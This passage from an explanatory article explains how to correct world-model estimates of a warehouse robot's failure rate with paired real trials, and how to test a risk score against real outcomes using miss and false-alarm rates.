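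The problem is worst when the paired trials all agree. If the model had correctly predicted all 50 outcomes, the variance of the differences would be zero, and the formula would give a margin of only 1.2 points. But at 95% confidence, 50 trials without a missed failure show only that the model misses failures in at most 5.8% of trials. With a simulated failure rate of 4%, the real rate could be almost 10%.

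Badithela and colleagues avoid this problem with a method that works for any sample size as long as the scores lie in a known range. Its intervals are wider because its guarantee doesn't depend on the normal approximation.

### What the correction covers

The correction is valid for the conditions the company sampled. *Beyond Binary Success* chooses its paired scenes at random from the full set, as do Badithela and colleagues. If the warehouse staff instead choose 50 easy scenes, the 6-point correction may be too small for the hard ones. The world model also has to be independent of the paired trials. If the company trains the model on those 50 outcomes and then uses them for the correction, the differences will look smaller than they are.

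A new batch of cardboard or a retrained policy requires new paired trials, because the model may miss more failures than before. Angelopoulos and colleagues extend their method to some kinds of distribution shift, but the company would have to know how conditions had changed.

Like any failure rate, the corrected 10% doesn't show how serious the failures are or which boxes they involve. Angelopoulos and colleagues give a version of the correction for quantiles, which the company could use to correct a value at risk. But 50 real trials will probably not include an accident that happens once in 1,000 trials, and the company can't stage some accidents. For such accidents, it still needs assumptions, or physical limits on what the robot can do.

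### Testing a risk score

The company might also want to use a score, such as the disagreement between its five models, to flag individual scenes. It should test any such score against real outcomes before relying on it.

A team should first set the statistic, the rollout settings, the threshold and the definition of a failure. Otherwise it could try many scores and keep one that fits by luck, just as the best of ten policies may have a low bound because of a lucky batch of rollouts.

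The threshold should come from separate data. Zhu and colleagues do this for an agent that uses a world model to decide whether to change its action. They apply conformal prediction to a set of calibration cases to get a margin for the model's error, and the agent changes its action only if the predicted benefit is larger than that margin. In tests on three sets of software tasks with a small language model, always following the world model reduced the average success rate from 63% to 51%. With the margin, the success rate rose to 92%.

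The test should cover several policies, because a score may work only for the policy on which the company developed it. *Beckmann World Models* (2026) compares predicted and measured scores for seven policies, with 300 paired trials for each. Even with 2,100 trials in total, seven policies are a small sample for judging how the model would do on an eighth.

The evaluator also has to decide whether a prediction concerns a policy, a scene or a single trial. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, calls for pairing predictions with real outcomes at a clearly defined unit of evaluation. *Inertial Video World Models* (2026) compares four policies on two drawer tasks and finds that success rates in its best model differ from the real ones by an average of 15.1 percentage points. Because the real rates come from separate trials, the paper treats this result as evidence about policies, not individual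 trials. Such a result can't validate a warning for a particular scene.

Suppose the company tests its score on eight policies with 50 real trials each, and the robot fails in 40 of the 400 trials:

| | Score gives a warning | No warning |
|---|---|---|
| Robot fails | 24 | 16 |
| Robot succeeds | 36 | 324 |

The score is right in 87% of trials. A score that never gave a warning would be right in 90%, so accuracy is a poor measure here. The miss rate is 16/40, or 40%, and the false-alarm rate is 36/360, or 10%. The robot failed in 40% of the trials with a warning and in about 5% of those without one, so the score is informative. It could help the company choose which scenes to try first, but it misses too many failures to be the only safeguard.

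The company should also report these figures for each policy. If 12 of the 16 misses came from the newest policy, the pooled miss rate would make the score look better than it is for the policy the company wants to deploy.

Kim and colleagues tested a similar score on robot tasks. It combines the model's estimated error with how well the recordings cover the actions being compared. They measured regret, which is how much worse the chosen action was than the best one available. In simulated block-pushing, the average regret was 0.06 for decisions rated trustworthy and 0.38 for the others. The visual quality of the generated videos did not indicate which decisions were good. These averages are good evidence that the score is useful, but a safety test would also need to measure the share of seriously bad decisions that were rated trustworthy.

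Measuring that share takes many real failures. To show with 95% confidence that a score misses fewer than 5% of failures, the score would have to catch 59 failures in a row. If the robot fails 4% of the time, that takes about 1,475 real trials. Testing mostly on difficult boxes would produce the failures sooner, but the miss rate would then apply to difficult boxes, and the score might miss a larger share of failures in ordinary scenes.
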